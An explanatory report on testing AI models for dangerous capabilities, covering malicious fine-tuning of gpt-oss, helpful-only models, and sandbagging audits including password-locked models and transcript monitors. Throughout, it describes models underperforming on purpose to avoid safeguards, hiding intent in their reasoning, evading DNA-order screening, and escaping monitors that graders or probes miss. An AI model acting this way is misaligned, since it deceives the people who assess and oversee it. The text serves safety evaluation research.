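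More attempts can also raise a score, but whether an attacker could make that many depends on the setting. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

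### Why a helpful-only model can still fall short

Removing refusals improves a model's test results only if refusals were lowering them. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so making it more compliant could do little to improve its results. It failed because it managed time badly, misused tools, gave up on promising approaches too soon or guessed the answer. Better supporting software might fix some of these problems, but a tester who stopped at the helpful-only version wouldn't find out.

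Some caution can also remain after helpful-only training. While working on biology tasks, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about whether it should refuse. Anthropic found that it generally helped with dangerous tasks even when it expressed concern about them. But reduced effort on a task would be harder to notice than a refusal.

A helpful-only score is better evidence of a model's capability than a score from the public product, but it is still only a lower bound, particularly if a user can train the model further.

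### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Further training by others is a serious possibility with open weights, because the developer can't stop it or recall the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

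Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They called this malicious fine-tuning and didn't release the resulting weights.

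For biology, OpenAI compared the worst-case gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, where possible, human experts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so if the worst-case gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the model scored lower on all but one, where it led by a single point. It did well on written questions but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

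Training made much less difference to hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks that required several linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The fine-tuned model had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and what it found helped only 4% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, but that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

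OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its open rivals, so the comparison probably underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals and overestimates how much gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might do better with gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI's training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and it didn't try putting back the dangerous documents it had filtered out before training.

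OpenAI's filtering had little visible effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without this cut. This doesn't contradict the better results from thorough filtering, because halving some of the data is much milder than removing nearly everything on a subject.

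### Open models since gpt-oss

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the study to support testing open models before release, since anyone can attack the bare weights with few restrictions. But the study's reassuring result applied to one model in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that open models might reach High if progress continued, and that a series of releases could reach that level gradually even if each improved little on the last.

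That second warning matters more as the comparison models improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open model from November 2026, with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and rates Beam's effect on four large-scale risks as "Limited". If the comparison models are already dangerous, a new model can add little to the risk and still be dangerous.

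Developers of open models have also started to delay releasing weights so that the models can be tested first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back its weights for two weeks while selected security companies and other partners evaluated it. A delay gives testers time to find problems, but it doesn't give the developer any more control over the model after the weights are released.

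### When the model holds back

In sandbagging, the model rather than its developer restricts the ability by underperforming in a test, and the developer may not know. A model could do this to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would bring. It could also learn to do so by accident, for instance if training against open refusals taught it to do poor work instead.

Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5's tests: 240 from AI research tasks, 500 from cyber tasks and 1,700 from biology tests of the helpful-only version. Claude Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and gave a separate score for anything else unusual or concerning.

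A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. There were nine:

- In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a serious attempt.
- In two, it decided not to try very hard to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.
- In one, the model considered a trick that would unfairly improve a program's measured speed and chose not to use it.

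Only the two screening cases look much like sandbagging. Even there, Anthropic wasn't sure that the answers were worse. Evading screening can conflict with the rest of the task, and models make similar compromises just to complete it. Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging, but that the helpful-only version's hesitation made its biology results slightly less certain.

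This is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious sandbagging. The cutoff for review was low, and nine transcripts out of 2,440 is less than 0.4%. But Anthropic called the check "lightweight", and it depended on another Claude model noticing the signs. Anthropic had previously found that Claude Opus 4.7 graded transcripts more generously when told that another copy of Claude had written them.

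The check also works best if a model writes down its intention to underperform. UK AISI tested whether models could follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. This shows that Mythos 5 can partly control what it reveals in its reasoning, though not that it used this ability to hide anything. If a model has this ability, a transcript with no sign of deliberate underperformance is weaker evidence that the model was trying its best.

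### A game to find the sandbaggers

Researchers can't easily check a sandbagging detector on ordinary models, because they don't know which ones are sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building models themselves, so they knew which ones were sandbagging. Researchers at UK AISI led the project, working with researchers from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and a second team had to identify those two.

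The two sandbaggers were password-locked, meaning they had learned to imitate a much weaker model unless a particular pattern appeared in the prompt. The first team could use that pattern to restore their normal performance and prove that the ability was still there. The team also gave some of the models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

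| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. In each phase they caught one of the two sandbaggers, but they wrongly accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The auditors' estimates may be more extreme than their real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

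Yew shows how much expectations can affect an audit. It was a copy of the model the auditors were using as a trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the auditors expected it to do better, and its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious. An automated transcript reader made a similar error with Baobab, treating a score close to 50% as a sign that the model was trying to look average.

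Probes for deception in the models' internal activity gave consistently high readings for Cedar. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because double negatives triggered the same probes in Baobab. Relying on the probes would have improved the auditors' guesses, but the auditors had no good way to know that during the game.

Training Cedar on one correct worked example of a task worked better, raising its scores above even its unlocked level. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised it by only 13, so that smaller increase would have been a poor measure of how much ability Oak was hiding.

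Honest models also improved sometimes. Baobab, one of the honest models, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which helped convince the auditors that it was sandbagging. Restoring hidden performance is therefore easier than proving that a model was hiding it. Restoring it may be enough for a developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely use this kind of training before measuring ability, without first establishing whether the model is sandbagging.

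Training the models not to refuse restored none of the performance that the sandbagging models were hiding. A helpful-only model could therefore comply with every request and still hide what it can do. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed across a broad range of tasks, but this method can fail when a model hides only one skill.

The game can't provide a general detection rate. It involved ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. The first team also directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning and be easier to catch, or it might resist the training that worked on Cedar. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the auditors identified one of two sandbaggers and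 accused no honest models.

There is also little evidence so far that ordinary models hide their abilities unprompted. UK AISI tested whether models would spontaneously sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. Sabotaging research is different from hiding an ability, but both would require a model to work against the people relying on it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test open models most fully. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Anyone with enough money could fine-tune gpt-oss to see whether OpenAI underestimated its capabilities, although they couldn't examine the exact versions OpenAI tested.

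Outsiders depend on the developer for access to closed models. CAISI scored Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on ExploitBench, close to the 40% that Anthropic reported, which is good evidence that Anthropic's figure is about right. UK AISI could test a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and read its full chain of thought. Few outsiders get that much access, and most have to rely on what the institutes and companies publish.

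Independent testers don't always agree with the developer. UK AISI found Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at completing a harmful side task without detection, while Anthropic found the opposite. They used different tests, so both results could be right. But Anthropic's results alone are more reassuring than the combined evidence justifies.

Government access to a model makes test results more independent, but it doesn't make them complete. UK AISI acknowledged that it had done only limited elicitation. It tested whether Mythos 5 would cheat or deceive when given impossible tasks, but couldn't draw confident conclusions because time was short and the model might have realised it was being tested.

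Other results come from the developer alone. Anthropic selected, graded and classified the transcripts in its sandbagging check, and its helpful-only models aren't available to the public. OpenAI ran its own worst-case training, though SecureBio took part in some of the testing. Outsiders can't repeat this work, though the companies may well have reported their results honestly, and several findings were inconvenient for them.

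Companies don't always say which version of a model they tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' disclosures and found that some had run their final safety tests on the released version, while others didn't say whether they had. OpenAI's gpt-oss study tested a near-final version, which it described as similar in ability to the released one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes many dangerous-capability tests as opaque. Secrecy can keep hazardous information from spreading, but it also makes results harder to verify or compare.

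The law now requires some of this evidence, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission presents a voluntary code of practice as one way for these providers to show compliance, and the code's safety chapter applies only to this small group. METR's (2025) sample company framework, based on the code, includes safety and security reports for each model, updates to those reports and record keeping.

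In the sample framework, public documentation is a separate item, so a company may have to record a test without having to publish everything about it. An outsider may then know that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities but not how the unrestricted version scored.
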